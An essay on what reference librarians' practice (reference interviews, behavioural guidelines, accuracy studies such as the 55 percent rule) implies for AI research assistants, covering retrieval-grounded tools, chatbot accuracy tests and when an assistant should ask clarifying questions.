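# What library reference practice implies for trustworthy AI research assistants

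## What reference librarians do and how AI research assistants work

Reference librarians help people find information. They take anyone's questions at a desk, by chat or by email, and search catalogues and databases with that person or on their behalf. The job dates back to at least 1876, when the American librarian Samuel Green compared an unanswered question at a library to a lost sale in a shop. AI research assistants, programs that search for publications and write an answer with citations, now do part of the same work. Librarians have spent decades writing down how to do this work well and testing whether the advice is sound, and people who build or choose an assistant can use that advice as a list of things to look for.

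### One question, two routes

Suppose a school nurse is writing a page of advice for parents and asks a librarian for anything on melatonin for children. A trained librarian asks questions before searching. The Reference and User Services Association, a division of the American Library Association, includes sample questions for this situation in its draft *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers 2022* (2022), among them "Please tell me more about your topic" and "What have you already found?" The nurse explains that several pupils have taken melatonin every night for over a year and that their parents want to know whether this is safe. The nurse already has a pharmacy leaflet and now wants recent research. The librarian restates the request as a search for recent studies only, on the safety of melatonin in school-age children who take it for longer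 than a year, and the nurse agrees.

Then they search, with the screen turned so that both can see it. The librarian explains the choice of database and why the search includes "adolescent" as well as "child". If the first results are nearly all trials lasting a few weeks, the librarian changes the search. They check how long each study followed the children and who paid for it. Before the nurse leaves, the librarian asks whether the search answered the nurse's question, explains how to get in touch again, and suggests a pharmacist for questions about any particular child.

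The nurse might instead type the same words into Undermind, an AI tool for searching scientific papers. According to Undermind, the software uses follow-up questions to clarify what the user needs, reads and evaluates hundreds of papers, and follows citations from one paper to the next. It then produces a report with in-line citations, so the nurse can trace a statement to its source. The nurse can refine the report, open the full texts and sign up for alerts about new papers.

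A chatbot that answers without searching is quicker still. It will give the nurse a fluent answer within seconds, perhaps with a few references at the bottom, but skipping the search greatly affects how far the nurse can trust those references.

### The interview and the transaction

The questioning at the start of the nurse's visit is called the reference interview. In it, a librarian finds out what a person needs, which may differ from what they first asked. This is normal, because people often start with a question they think a library worker can answer, or say only as much as they care to tell a stranger.

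A reference transaction is the whole exchange, from the question to the close. American libraries count these transactions for their annual statistics. RUSA's *Reference Services* reproduces the national standard, under which an exchange counts, however long it takes, if library staff know, use, recommend, interpret or teach the use of an information source. Telling someone where the printer is does not count. A transaction should "ideally" include a reference interview, so an exchange without one still counts. A library can therefore report its transactions without knowing whether people got what they needed.

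RUSA's *Definitions of Reference* (2021) is broader and deliberately leaves out counting. It defines reference as "providing assistance by using expertise in response to an information need". This wording does not clearly require a librarian, though the accompanying examples all describe library staff at work.

### The 2023 behavioural guidelines

The profession's standard account of good conduct at the reference desk is RUSA's *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers* (2023). A committee began work on the first version in 1992, the association's board approved it in 1996, and revisions followed in 2004, 2013 and 2023. RUSA's *Documents by Topic* still lists the 2023 text as current. According to the 2022 draft, the committee originally wanted to identify observable behaviour that correlated with users' good opinion of the service. Users can be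 happy with a wrong answer, and separate research examines how often reference desks give one.

The 2023 text has six areas. Inclusion, which is new as a heading, covers offering several ways to ask, including remote ones, and dealing with people on their own terms and without assumptions. Approachability applies while a person is still deciding whether this is a safe place to ask a question. The library worker puts other tasks aside, greets the person and avoids jargon.

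The reference interview is part of engagement. The library worker lets the person state the need in full, asks both open questions and closed ones (which have short, definite answers), then restates the question and asks for confirmation. The worker also avoids judging the topic. A companion document from 2025, RUSA's *Professional Competencies for Reference and User Services Librarians*, lists what to find out: how current the information has to be, in what format and language, and how much the person already knows.

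During the search, the library worker asks what the person has already tried, shares the screen, and explains the choice of sources and search terms. The person can also take the keyboard and search with guidance. The next step in the guidelines is evaluation, in which the worker helps the person judge the material for accuracy, authority, bias and currency, if needed by lateral reading, which means leaving a source to see what others report about it. At closure, the worker confirms that the person has what they needed and invites them to come back. If the question is beyond the library's scope, the worker explains that and helps find an institution that can handle it.

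Some of these practices have no real counterpart in software. A program has no colleagues to call over when a queue forms, and users don't need help telling it apart from other customers. But programs can differ in whether they ask clarifying questions, show their searches, help users judge sources, and check at the end that the answer was useful.

### Answering from memory

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing. At each point in the text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training procedure then adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token more probable. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to work through problems in steps. After training, only the weights remain. They hold a great deal of information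 about the training text, but not as a collection of documents that anyone could open and read.

When a person types in a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In symbols, the probability of an answer made of tokens w₁ to wₙ, given a question q, is

P(w₁ … wₙ | q) = P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

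This procedure produces references the same way it produces any other string of words. If thousands of documents in the training text cite a famous paper, the correct citation is probably the most likely continuation. For a minor paper on melatonin, the most likely continuation may be a surname from the right field, a relevant journal and a plausible title. None of the probabilities being multiplied depends on whether any catalogue holds the work.

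Dementia Researcher's *Using AI for a Literature Review, Without Fake References* (2026), a guide from a British network for early-career scientists, calls this the one predictable way in which AI-assisted literature reviews go wrong. It adds that some of the references are real, which is arguably the worst part because they make the fake ones more believable. The guide advises against trusting general chatbots to find papers. That rule is now a little too simple, because ChatGPT and Claude can both run search tools, and the same chatbot may answer one question from memory and the next from documents. Readers therefore need to find out whether the chatbot looked anything up for the answer they are reading.

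### Answering from documents

A retrieval-grounded assistant fetches documents first and writes its answer from them, with citations. Engineers call the method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. For the nurse's question it would go roughly like this:

1. The program interprets the question, including any limits it implies, such as a publication date.
2. It turns the question into a search. One way is a Boolean query, which joins different concepts with AND and synonyms with OR: melatonin AND (child OR adolescent OR paediatric) AND (safety OR "long-term"). Another is an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that the program can look for documents whose numbers lie close to those of the question. Librarians know this second way as semantic search.
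3. A search engine returns a ranked list of records, and the program keeps the top ones.
4. The program places the text of those records, which may be abstracts or longer passages, in front of the model together with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
5. The model writes the answer, and the program links its statements to the records.

The librarian Aaron Tay, who tests and writes about these tools, points out that "AI search" in a database can mean interpreting the question, rewriting it as a Boolean query or matching documents to it by meaning, and that each can fail differently. *AI Search capabilities in Scopus are expanding* (Tay, 2026) gives the example of a well-built Boolean query that returns precise but irrelevant results because it is based on a misreading of the question. Librarians conduct reference interviews to prevent the same mistake.

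In the last step, the model still generates text token by token from probabilities, but its input now includes the abstract of a real study. This makes words that agree with the study far more probable, though not certain. The model's weights still influence the text, and nothing in the procedure prevents a sentence from claiming more than its source supports.

### What a deep research agent adds

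A deep research agent runs many searches instead of one and writes a long cited report. Elsevier, which owns the Scopus database, says on the product page *Scopus AI* that its version draws up a research plan, searches the database extensively, refines its strategy as new findings come in and combines the findings in a report. This is closer to what the librarian did for the nurse, where the first results changed the second search.

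AI research tools vary a good deal in how much freedom the software has. In *Who Decides What the AI Sees?*, Tay (2026) defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal. Not every deep research tool meets that definition. Tay's *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me* explains that several earlier academic tools, including Undermind Classic and Google's Scholar Labs, followed a fixed internal workflow. They searched at length, but the order of the steps did not depend on what they found.

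A true agent also selects where to search. When Tay connected a model to several scholarly search services and repeatedly gave it the same prompt, the model sometimes used the citation database scite, sometimes the search engine Consensus and occasionally both. It consistently skipped Primo, the library's own search system, even where Primo was the most logical choice. A librarian who skipped Primo could explain why to the patron.

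### The tools in late 2026

Many of the current tools are built into databases that university libraries already pay for. Scopus with AI answers questions with a referenced summary and includes the deep research function described above. Elsevier also sells LeapSpace, a research workspace with access to much more full text. It draws on more than 23 million full-text articles and books and over 100 million Scopus records, according to the September 2026 press release *Elsevier LeapSpace Sets a New Standard for Research-Grade AI*. Web of Science, the main rival to Scopus, has Smart Search, which combines word matching with embeddings. According to Clarivate's *Smart Search*, it will soon be the default for all users. Primo Research Assistant uses a pipeline that its makers fixed in advance to answer from library search results, with citations.

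Google Scholar, which offers Scholar Labs, added a feature in August 2026 that summarizes a single paper around the user's question. Google Scholar's *Quick Read* (2026) describes three parts of the summary: what the paper offers on the question, how its authors approached it, and which caveats apply. The link to the summary appears only for papers the user can access.

Among the independent companies, Elicit searches over 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials, attaches citations sentence by sentence, and launched a research agent in August 2026. Undermind works both on its own site and inside Claude and ChatGPT, so specialist tools are getting hard to distinguish from general chatbots. The newest tools are two Google DeepMind add-ons for the company's agent software, which Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues (2026) presented in *Google Antigravity* on 1 December. One assembles datasets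 from the literature, and the other checks citations.

Nearly all of these descriptions come from the companies selling the products. Undermind, for instance, says on its website that its search continues until it has found everything. That claim is hard to verify because users don't have a list of the papers the search missed.

### Three questions about a citation

Suppose an assistant tells the nurse that long-term melatonin does not delay puberty, and cites a review. The review may be invented, or it may be real but not support the claim, for example because it covers only adults. Researchers use the term citation faithfulness for whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. Even a real review that fully supports the claim may be a poor choice, because a larger review has since reached a different conclusion or because it is too technical for the parents who will read it.

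These take different amounts of work to check. A program can often check the first by looking up the paper's DOI, the permanent identifier most journal articles carry, and comparing the title and authors. The second requires someone or another program to read the source. The third cannot be settled from the citation and the paper alone, because it depends on what the person needed and what else has been published on the subject.

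People who evaluate these tools do not always cover all three questions. Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, tested whether each record's DOI led to a real paper and whether its details were accurate, and separately measured how far the tools' results overlapped with a set of papers that a librarian had found. These tests address the first question and, if one accepts the librarian's set as the standard, a good part of the third. They do not address the second, which is reasonable for a study of the search stage. Dementia Researcher gives its readers a simpler rule, which is to leave out of their work any paper they cannot open. This rules out invented references and lets readers check the second question, but a reader who has opened the wrong paper may never learn that there was a better one.

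The second and third questions can also have different answers. An assistant can cite the best available review but misreport its finding. The citation still helps a nurse who opens the review, but the assistant's sentence misleads a nurse who copies it into the advice for parents.

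## How accurately reference desks answer, and what improves it

Reference librarians are a useful model for AI assistants only if their methods get people correct answers. Researchers have tested this for more than fifty years, mostly by sending people to reference desks with questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Librarians answered about 55 percent of these questions correctly. The tests probably understate librarians' everyday accuracy, and they suggest that a few simple habits matter more than the size of the library. Since 2023, librarians have also been testing chatbots. Some chatbots have scored well above 55 percent, but hardly any of these studies allow a fair comparison with a librarian.

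### Testing librarians without telling them

People behave differently when they know someone is grading them. Terry Crowley and Thomas Childers, two library researchers, therefore developed a method called unobtrusive testing. A proxy, often a library student with some training, poses as an ordinary user, asks a question from a prepared list and records the answer. The researchers check it against the answer they already have. The method only works for questions with a settled answer, so researchers learn little from it about how a librarian would handle the nurse's request for research on melatonin.

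Peter Hernon and Charles McClure published the best-known test of this kind in 1986. According to *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected* (Tewell, 2010), they picked 26 libraries, one public and one academic in each city, from a federal program that supplies libraries with US government publications. They wrote 15 questions that those publications could answer, so every library should have had the answers in its collection. Over four months, graduate students asked 390 questions in total, putting seven to the general reference librarians and eight to the government documents librarians at each library.

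The librarians answered 241 questions correctly, or 62 percent. The documents librarians scored 65 percent and the general reference librarians 59 percent. Two-thirds of the correct answers came within three minutes and 89 percent within five.

In 64 percent of the failures, the librarian gave wrong data. In another 20 percent the librarian said "don't know" and offered no further help, and in 15 percent the librarian said that the library had no source that would answer the question, which was presumably a mistake given how Hernon and McClure had chosen the libraries. Out of all 390 questions, about one in four ended with wrong information and about one in thirteen with "don't know." The 62 percent figure counts both outcomes equally as failures, although a person who hears "don't know" at least knows to keep looking. Librarians offered a referral in only 17 percent of all interactions.

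Hernon and McClure put their result together with earlier studies, in which librarians had answered between 50 and 62 percent of questions correctly, and proposed the "55 percent rule". The rule is that reference librarians correctly answer about 55 percent of factual and bibliographic questions (bibliographic questions are about publications, such as which agency issued a report). People sometimes misquote it as the share of users who leave satisfied. Hernon and McClure also asked whether a service with this record deserved so much of a library's staff and budget, and the rule has understandably had critics.

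### How much the 55 percent rule proves

*Alternatives to Deception*, a blog post by a Princeton librarian, summarizes the most damaging criticism of these tests, which Andrew Hubbertz made in 2005. Test designers leave out questions that almost every library or almost no library can answer correctly, because those questions don't help tell libraries apart. The remaining questions are of middling difficulty, so the average score is middling too.

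A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a researcher drafts 20 questions. Librarians would get ten of them right 95 percent of the time, eight of them 55 percent of the time and two of them 5 percent of the time. The average over all 20 is

(10 × 95 + 8 × 55 + 2 × 5) / 20 = 70 percent.

If the researcher drops the ten easy questions and the two hard ones, the same librarians score 55 percent.

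Hubbertz concluded that unobtrusive tests can compare libraries or two ways of running a service, but can't measure how good reference service is overall. Even the comparisons need a uniform test, in which everyone gets the same questions, and Hubbertz found that many published studies had not used one. The gap between 65 and 59 percent in Hernon and McClure's results seems to have this problem. The two groups of librarians answered separate sets of questions, so the documents librarians may have had an easier set.

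Two studies by Neal Kaske and Julie Arnold suggest how much accuracy depends on the questions asked. Nilsen (2004) reports in *The Library Visit Study* that in 2002 they sent 12 test questions to the chat and e-mail services of 36 libraries. The e-mail services answered 59.8 percent correctly and the chat services 54.8 percent, about what the rule would predict. Three years later, they published a study of real questions put to the University of Maryland's chat service. They reviewed 419 questions in 351 transcripts and judged that the staff had answered 91.72 percent correctly.

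The real questions were mostly easy. According to *Alternatives to Deception*, 41 percent were about the library's own policies and procedures, 16 percent were about whether it owned a particular item, and only 3 percent were research questions. The library itself could also explain part of the difference, since this was one university rather than 36 services. I don't expect either figure to predict how well a librarian handles a hard research question, because the test questions were selected for difficulty and the real ones were mostly routine.

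Defenders of the method had answered some of these complaints long before Hubbertz wrote. They said that unobtrusive testing was meant to cover only factual and bibliographic questions, that researchers using other methods had got similar results, and that careful studies do check the reliability of their questions. This is a fair defence of the method, but a weaker defence of the rule, because people routinely quote the rule as a judgement on reference work in general.

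The fake questions also raise an ethical objection. The Princeton librarian regards them as fraud and a waste of librarians' time, and points out that chat services already hold plenty of real transcripts for researchers to study. Testing a chatbot avoids this problem, because an evaluator can ask it the same question a hundred times without taking up a librarian's time.

### Training and accuracy in Maryland

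Hubbertz's criticism doesn't rule out comparisons, and the most useful one comes from Maryland. Dyson (1999), *Improving Quality of Documents Reference Service*, describes the project from inside the state's education department, whose library division ran it. It started in 1981, when several library administrators asked the division for help measuring their reference service. After a pilot in five library systems, the division surveyed the state in 1983. Proxies asked the same 40 questions at each of 60 branches, half in person and half by telephone, for a total of 2,400 questions. Twenty-two of Maryland's 24 public library systems took part.

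This was a uniform test of the kind that Hubbertz later asked for. The questions were "moderately difficult", and the result was in line with the 55 percent rule. The division also recorded what the librarians did while answering and looked for what distinguished the successful transactions. A set of basic communication behaviours that any librarian could choose to adopt predicted correct answers. The size of the reference collection, the number of staff, how busy the desk was and how long the transaction took made no difference.

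A branch can't answer from a book it doesn't have, so collections must matter for some questions, even if they did not for these 40. The behaviour could also result from accuracy rather than cause it, since a librarian who has just found a good answer is probably more inclined to ask whether it helps than one who has found nothing. Some librarians may also be better at every part of the job.

To find out whether the behaviours cause better answers, the division next designed a three-day workshop to change them. It trained more than two hundred staff from fourteen library systems. Participants prepared beforehand and did further assignments between sessions. They practised on real questions from library users, taking turns as librarian, patron and observer.

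Dyson acknowledges that much workplace training is never applied on the job, and the workshop's designers planned for that. Staff went home with a checklist of the model behaviours and an action plan, and were coached by both their managers and a colleague. Dyson calls the coaching by colleagues the cornerstone of the training, because a new way of talking to people feels awkward at first and is easy to drop.

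The division then surveyed the same 60 branches again. Trained librarians answered more than 77 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 percent for untrained librarians. Dyson says analysis showed that the difference was "due to the training".

That is stronger than the design can support. Dyson never mentions random assignment, and without it the two groups may have differed from the start. Library systems that send their staff on a three-day course may already have better staff, or managers who care more about reference work. Dyson's account gives some reason to suspect this, since the best-performing library also had supervisors who strongly supported the behaviours. Dyson gives only the overall result for 1983, not how the trained librarians had scored before the training. The division also had an interest in the outcome, because it designed and taught the workshop, ran the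 survey and reported the result.

Even so, a gap of 17 points is large, and it appeared on a test where neither group knew it was being tested. I think the training probably helped, but by less than 17 points. Two more surveys, the last in 1994, brought the total to more than 11,000 questions. By then the lowest-scoring library system in the state was doing better than the highest-scoring one had in 1983. That is an impressive improvement, although libraries changed in many other ways over those eleven years.

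### How often librarians do what the guidelines recommend

The Library Visit Study at the University of Western Ontario shows how often library staff follow the advice in practice. Library students took a question of their own to a Canadian library, wrote down step by step what happened, and said whether they would go back to the same person. Nilsen compares 261 visits to physical desks, made between 1991 and 2000, with 42 attempts to use chat or e-mail services in 2003. Two of the e-mails got no reply, leaving 40 online transactions.

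| What happened | 261 desk visits | 40 online transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Staff conducted a reference interview | 49% | 20% |
| Staff made an unmonitored referral | 37% | 28% |
| Staff asked a follow-up question | 36% | 30% |

The 36 and 30 percent in the last row are the shares of transactions in which staff asked a follow-up question. Nilsen's own table mislabels them "lack of follow-up", but the article's discussion gives the correct meaning and reports that 70 percent of the online transactions had no follow-up question.

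The researchers counted a desk visit as including a reference interview if the librarian asked even one question about what the person needed, at any point, or repeated the person's key words and paused for them to go on. Half of the visits still didn't qualify. In an unmonitored referral, the librarian sends a person to a source without finding out whether it proved useful, for instance by handing over a call number and suggesting a browse. Online, the equivalent is a list of web addresses. The researchers assumed that a librarian who called a site good had checked it, so the true rate of unmonitored referrals online may be higher than 28 percent.

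The drop in interviews from 49 percent at the desk to 20 percent online comes entirely from e-mail. Staff conducted an interview in 8 of the 15 chats, about the same rate as at the desk, and in none of the 25 answered e-mails. Fifteen chats are too few to settle much, but it makes sense that people ask fewer questions when each one means waiting for another message.

The students were willing to return after 65 percent of the desk visits and 62 percent of the online attempts. Nilsen did not check whether the answers were correct, and the students in the online group were further along in their training and perhaps harder to please. Designers of AI assistants can choose between two standards, the practice of the librarians in this study and RUSA's behavioural guidelines. An assistant that asked a clarifying question half the time would match the librarians but fall well short of the guidelines.

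Nahyun Kwon and Vicki Gregory tested the guidelines themselves, in their 2004 version. They matched 422 chat transcripts from a public library system with surveys that the users had filled in. According to their abstract, which the library blog Stephen's Lighthouse reposted, users were more satisfied when librarians showed six of the ten recommended types of behaviour. Five of these were strong predictors of satisfaction:

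- listening in a receptive and cordial way
- searching with or for the person
- providing information sources
- asking whether the answer was complete
- inviting the person to come back

Clarifying questions are not on this list, but they may still be useful, because Kwon and Gregory measured satisfaction rather than accuracy. Surveys also miss many people who gave up. Nilsen mentions a university chat service where 600 sessions produced only 130 completed questionnaires. The Maryland surveys are therefore better evidence that good communication leads to correct answers, while Kwon and Gregory's results show which parts of that communication users notice and like.

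### Putting real reference questions to chatbots

Tests of chatbots on library questions vary a lot, partly because the questions themselves vary. *Library LedAI* (Rodriguez, Szydlowski and Cai, 2025) lists some of the questions people typed into the San José State University library's chatbot in 2023, including "What is pi?", a request for information on manga and a question about whether the bot was ChatGPT. A high score on questions like these would be very weak evidence of how well a chatbot would answer the nurse's question.

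The largest test with serious questions comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where doctors send clinical questions to medical librarians and get back a written summary of the evidence. For *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* (2025), Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues gave 216 archived questions to the hospital's own version of GPT-4 in the spring of 2024, and the model answered from memory. The librarians had first identified the critical points in each original summary. They counted GPT-4's answer as correct if it contained all of them, partially correct if it contained some and incorrect if it contained none.

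GPT-4 got 180 answers correct (83.3 percent), 35 partially correct and one incorrect, in which it named a different gene from the one in the librarian's summary. These are good results for a model without access to any documents. Its references were much worse. In a random sample of 66 answers, GPT-4 had supplied 162 references without being asked. The librarians could confirm the existence of only 60, so a doctor could easily have received a correct answer with no real reference to support it.

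Several choices made the test easier than it sounds. The librarians split complicated requests into single questions and reworded some for clarity before giving them to GPT-4. They also left out every question for which the original librarian had found no answer in the literature, so the test didn't show whether GPT-4 would respond that it didn't know or make something up. Nobody checked the accuracy of any facts in GPT-4's answers that were not in the librarian's summary.

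In *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* (Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues, 2026), the same team tested five free chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Grok-3. The team used 45 new questions that chatbots had written, to avoid giving hospital data to outside companies. Between January and April 2025, information scientists (here, medical librarians) wrote their own summaries and the team collected the chatbots' answers. Pairs of information scientists then compared the main points.

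Only 47 of the 225 chatbot answers (20.9 percent) matched the human summary completely, down from 83 percent, mostly because the definition of a match was stricter. An answer now counted as only partially aligned if either the chatbot or the human made a point that the other had left out. In 151 of the 177 partially aligned answers, the two agreed on everything that both covered. Together with the complete matches, that makes 198 of the 225 answers (88 percent) that did not contradict the information scientist on any shared point.

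The information scientists made extra points in 132 comparisons, and the chatbots did so in 70. The information scientists also wrote more, averaging about 1,670 words, while the chatbots' averages ranged from 286 to 497. Blasingame and colleagues estimate that a summary has historically taken about eight hours to write. They do not yet know whether the extra points on either side were correct or useful, and they plan to study that next.

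Results from general university libraries are weaker, and the models are older. In 2025, Sharon Yang and S. Whitfield of Rider University published a comparison of chatbots on 28 questions from the library's chat service. Shen (2026) reviews it in *Popular GenAI Chatbots Vary in Capabilities to Answer Academic Reference Questions*. The two librarians rated each answer on a scale of roughly 0 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, friendliness and instructiveness, for a maximum of 1,120 points per chatbot. Gemini scored 592, ChatGPT 4.0 scored 542, ChatGPT 3.5 scored 502 and Copilot scored 433.

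Gemini's answers earned 53 percent of the possible points on the ten-point ratings, but a friendly wrong answer still earned points, so this is not an accuracy rate. The four chatbots did not differ significantly in accuracy. Shen notes that the raters worked at the library, knew which chatbot had written each answer, and did not report when they ran the test.

Lai's *How Well Does ChatGPT Handle Reference Inquiries* is the earliest careful test of a chatbot on reference questions. Lai took 58 questions that people had e-mailed to McGill University's music library and gave them to the free ChatGPT of February 2023, which could not search. On Lai's scale of 1 to 3, the answers averaged 2.52 for completeness but 1.79 for accuracy. Nine answers were entirely correct, 28 mixed correct and incorrect information, and 21 contained nothing correct.

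One of Lai's examples also shows what a good librarian adds. Someone wanted to identify a Mozart quintet that a friend had heard on the radio and that apparently had a connection to McGill. ChatGPT wrongly described the Menuhin Ensemble as a student group at McGill University. A library staff member worked out that the friend had probably meant the clarinettist Anthony McGill, and sent a link to a performance.

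These tests are dated. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day news in February 2026, and the best answered more than 90 percent correctly. These were not library questions, and their multiple-choice format made them easier than questions at a reference desk. But ChatGPT could not look up same-day news in early 2023, so Lai's scores are a poor guide to an assistant that searches.

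### Which comparisons with librarians are fair

Comparing GPT-4's 83 percent with Hernon and McClure's 62 percent cannot show whether GPT-4 is more accurate than librarians. The librarians answered questions about government documents that the researchers had chosen for a test, while GPT-4 answered clinical questions that librarians had already answered.

The 83 percent figure also doesn't show whether GPT-4 did better or worse than the Vanderbilt librarians, because their summaries were the answer key. The librarians would have scored 100 percent by definition, and GPT-4 would have lost points for correcting a librarian's mistake. The figure is a fair measure of how often the model reproduced what a professional had found. The 2026 study is fairer in one respect, because people and chatbots answered the same new questions at about the same time. It supports a comparison of what each side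 covered, but it doesn't show who was right, and one rater in each pair had written the human summary.

An earlier Rider study, Yang and Mason's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2023), rated ChatGPT and reference librarians on the same real questions for accuracy, relevance and friendliness, and the librarians "markedly outperformed" ChatGPT. This is the closest of these studies to a direct comparison, and Lai and the 2025 Rider study did not score librarians. However, ChatGPT's main weakness was that it did not know the library's policies, which a current assistant with access to the library's website could look up.

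Scoring rules can also bias a comparison. Hanging Together's *Implementing an AI reference chatbot at the University of Calgary Library* reports that staff give the library's chatbot 2 out of 5 when it fails to answer a research question on a topic that the library's website doesn't cover. That score is reasonable for deciding what to fix next, but Hernon and McClure would have given a librarian no credit for the same performance.

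A fair test would send the same questions to reference desks and current AI assistants in the same month, with an answer key written by neither side and graders who could not tell which answers came from people. It would include some questions that have no good answer, and it would check the references in the answers. The proxies asking the questions would also need to reply to follow-up questions from librarians and assistants, whereas the 2025 Rider study gave each chatbot only the user's opening question.

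## Finding out what the person needs

People who come to a reference desk have to describe something they don't know, to a stranger, in terms the library can act on. Their first attempt often leaves out something important. Librarians have techniques for finding out what is missing, but most AI assistants seldom use them. When a request is vague, an assistant usually picks one interpretation and answers that. Whether this is a mistake depends on how likely the interpretation is to be right and how much trouble a clarifying question would cause.

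### Why first questions mislead

The classic account dates from 1968, when Robert Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, described four levels of need:

1. The visceral need is a vague dissatisfaction that the person can't yet put into words.
2. The conscious need is a rambling description in the person's head, which they might try out on a colleague.
3. The formalized need is a clear statement of what they want to find out.
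4. The compromised need is the question they actually put to the library, after they have reshaped it to fit what they think the library can supply.

The school nurse probably started with some unease about pupils who took melatonin every night. This became a clear question about whether children can safely take it for more than a year. But at the desk, the nurse left out long-term use and asked for anything on melatonin for children, because a library seems like a place to find material on a subject.

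Taylor gives odder examples. One person asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* but was working on a company proposal about commercial aviation. Another wanted to check whether a certain place existed and ended up with a search on rat repellents. In each case the librarian had to work back from the compromised question to the formalized one, or even to the conscious need, and then turn that into a search that suited the library's files.

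According to Taylor, librarians find out what a person needs by gathering five kinds of information: the subject, the reason for the request, the person's background, how the request fits the way the files are organized, and what sort of answer the person will accept. Taylor thought the reason was probably the most important. People who can't define the information they want can often explain why they want it.

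Taylor based this account on taped interviews with librarians who mostly served specialists such as engineers. The interviews contain no counts, and librarians may better remember the cases where their questions helped. The four levels came from Taylor's earlier work, so they are better treated as a useful way to think about questions than as a finding.

More recent data from an AI assistant fit the account fairly well. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, followed three junior researchers who used DR Tulu, an open deep research agent, for two weeks. When a report didn't satisfy them, the researchers rewrote the question and tried again. Wen and colleagues collected 203 pairs of first and final questions, and in 176 pairs the final question added information missing from the first. Of these 176 first questions, 45 percent lacked a limit on scope, such as a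 period, place or population, 37 percent lacked a precise technical term, and 33 percent lacked a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare.

The sample excludes questions that worked the first time, so it can't show how often first questions mislead. The researchers may also have first seen some of the missing terms in DR Tulu's report, in which case a librarian couldn't have got those terms from them beforehand.

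### An interview, step by step

Suppose a tenant asks a librarian where the law books are. The librarian could correctly answer by pointing to the shelf, but instead asks, "What kind of legal information are you hoping to find?" This is an open question, because the tenant can answer it in their own words. The tenant says it's something to do with renting.

The librarian then asks, "What happened that you'd like help with?" Brenda Dervin and Patricia Dewdney proposed this kind of question in 1986 and called it a neutral question. It is an open question about the person's situation, what is holding them up, or what they hope to do with the information. "Why do you want to know?" has much the same purpose but can sound like a demand for a justification. The tenant explains that they moved out two months ago and the landlord kept part of the deposit.

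Next the librarian asks what the tenant has already tried. The tenant has read a website that gives a deadline for returning deposits, but the site describes another country's law. The librarian now knows to avoid that source and that the tenant may have picked up a wrong idea from it.

The librarian then asks closed questions, such as "Was the flat in this city?" and "Did you have a written lease?", to find the right law.

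Finally the librarian restates the request, "So you want to know how long a landlord here has to return a deposit?" The tenant says no, the money came on time, but the landlord kept half of it for cleaning. The librarian then asks whether the tenant wants the rules on cleaning charges and a sample letter disputing them, and the tenant says yes. The first restatement was wrong, but the tenant corrected it in one sentence. Without it, the librarian would have searched for the wrong thing.

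The order of the questions matters. If the librarian had begun with "Are you being evicted?", the tenant would have learned only that the librarian had guessed wrong. One of Taylor's librarians described guessing in this way when someone wanted information on "contact terminals". The librarian suggested spring terminals, then soldered ones, before learning that the person meant the wrapped type. The guessing succeeded only because the librarian had worked in radio engineering and could picture the alternatives.

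Neutral questions also lead people to reveal private matters, such as a dispute with a landlord, so RUSA says librarians must apply confidentiality laws and policies in a reference interview. An AI assistant that asks people about their circumstances needs similar rules about what it stores.

### The dispute over interviewing everyone

Not everyone accepts that the librarian should have questioned the tenant at all. In 1986 Patrick Wilson defended what he called the face value rule, under which a librarian takes a clear question as it stands. But in their textbook *Conducting the Reference Interview*, Catherine Ross, Kirsti Nilsen and Marie Radford say they think a librarian can almost never safely skip the interview.

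The two sides disagree mainly about whether a librarian can tell from the wording that a question needs no discussion. Wilson's rule works well if people who ask clear questions usually need what they ask for. Taylor's examples count against it, because a request for a copy of *Aviation Week* is clear even when the person needs something else. But Taylor picked those examples because they were surprising, and many people who ask for a magazine just want to read it.

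Even if interviews improve accuracy on average, as the previous section discussed, they could still waste the time of everyone who asked for exactly what they wanted. A sensible compromise is to hand over the magazine and ask whether the person is looking for anything in particular. This takes only a few seconds for the reader who just wanted the magazine, and it gives the person with the company proposal a chance to mention it.

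### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an assistant can either ask what a request means or answer it right away. The request has two possible readings, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. An answer is worth 1 if it fits what the person meant and 0 if it doesn't. If the assistant guesses the likelier reading, its answer is worth 0.6 on average.

If the assistant asks first, and the person's reply makes clear what they need, the answer is worth 1 − c, where c is the burden of the question. This burden includes the time and irritation of answering, measured as a share of what the right answer is worth. Asking is better when 1 − c is greater than 0.6, so when c is below 0.4. A ten-second question takes away a large share of the value of a film's release date, but very little of the value of a literature review.

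The assistant could also cover both readings in one reply. That reply would be longer and less thorough on each reading, so suppose it is worth 0.8 whichever reading is right. Asking is then better only if c is below 0.2. Covering every reading is a strong alternative to asking when there are two readings with short answers, but a weak one when there are six readings or each answer needs a report.

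The person may also correct a wrong guess. If they always notice the mistake and correcting it lowers the value by 0.1, the value of guessing is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, which leaves hardly any reason to ask. However, people who use a research assistant often don't know the subject well, and they may not notice that the answer is about something slightly different. If they catch only half of the wrong guesses, the value drops to 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.78.

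| What the assistant does without asking | Average value | Ask if the question costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses the likelier reading | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Covers both readings in one reply | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Guesses, and the person corrects every wrong guess | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Guesses, and the person corrects half of the wrong guesses | 0.78 | 0.22 |

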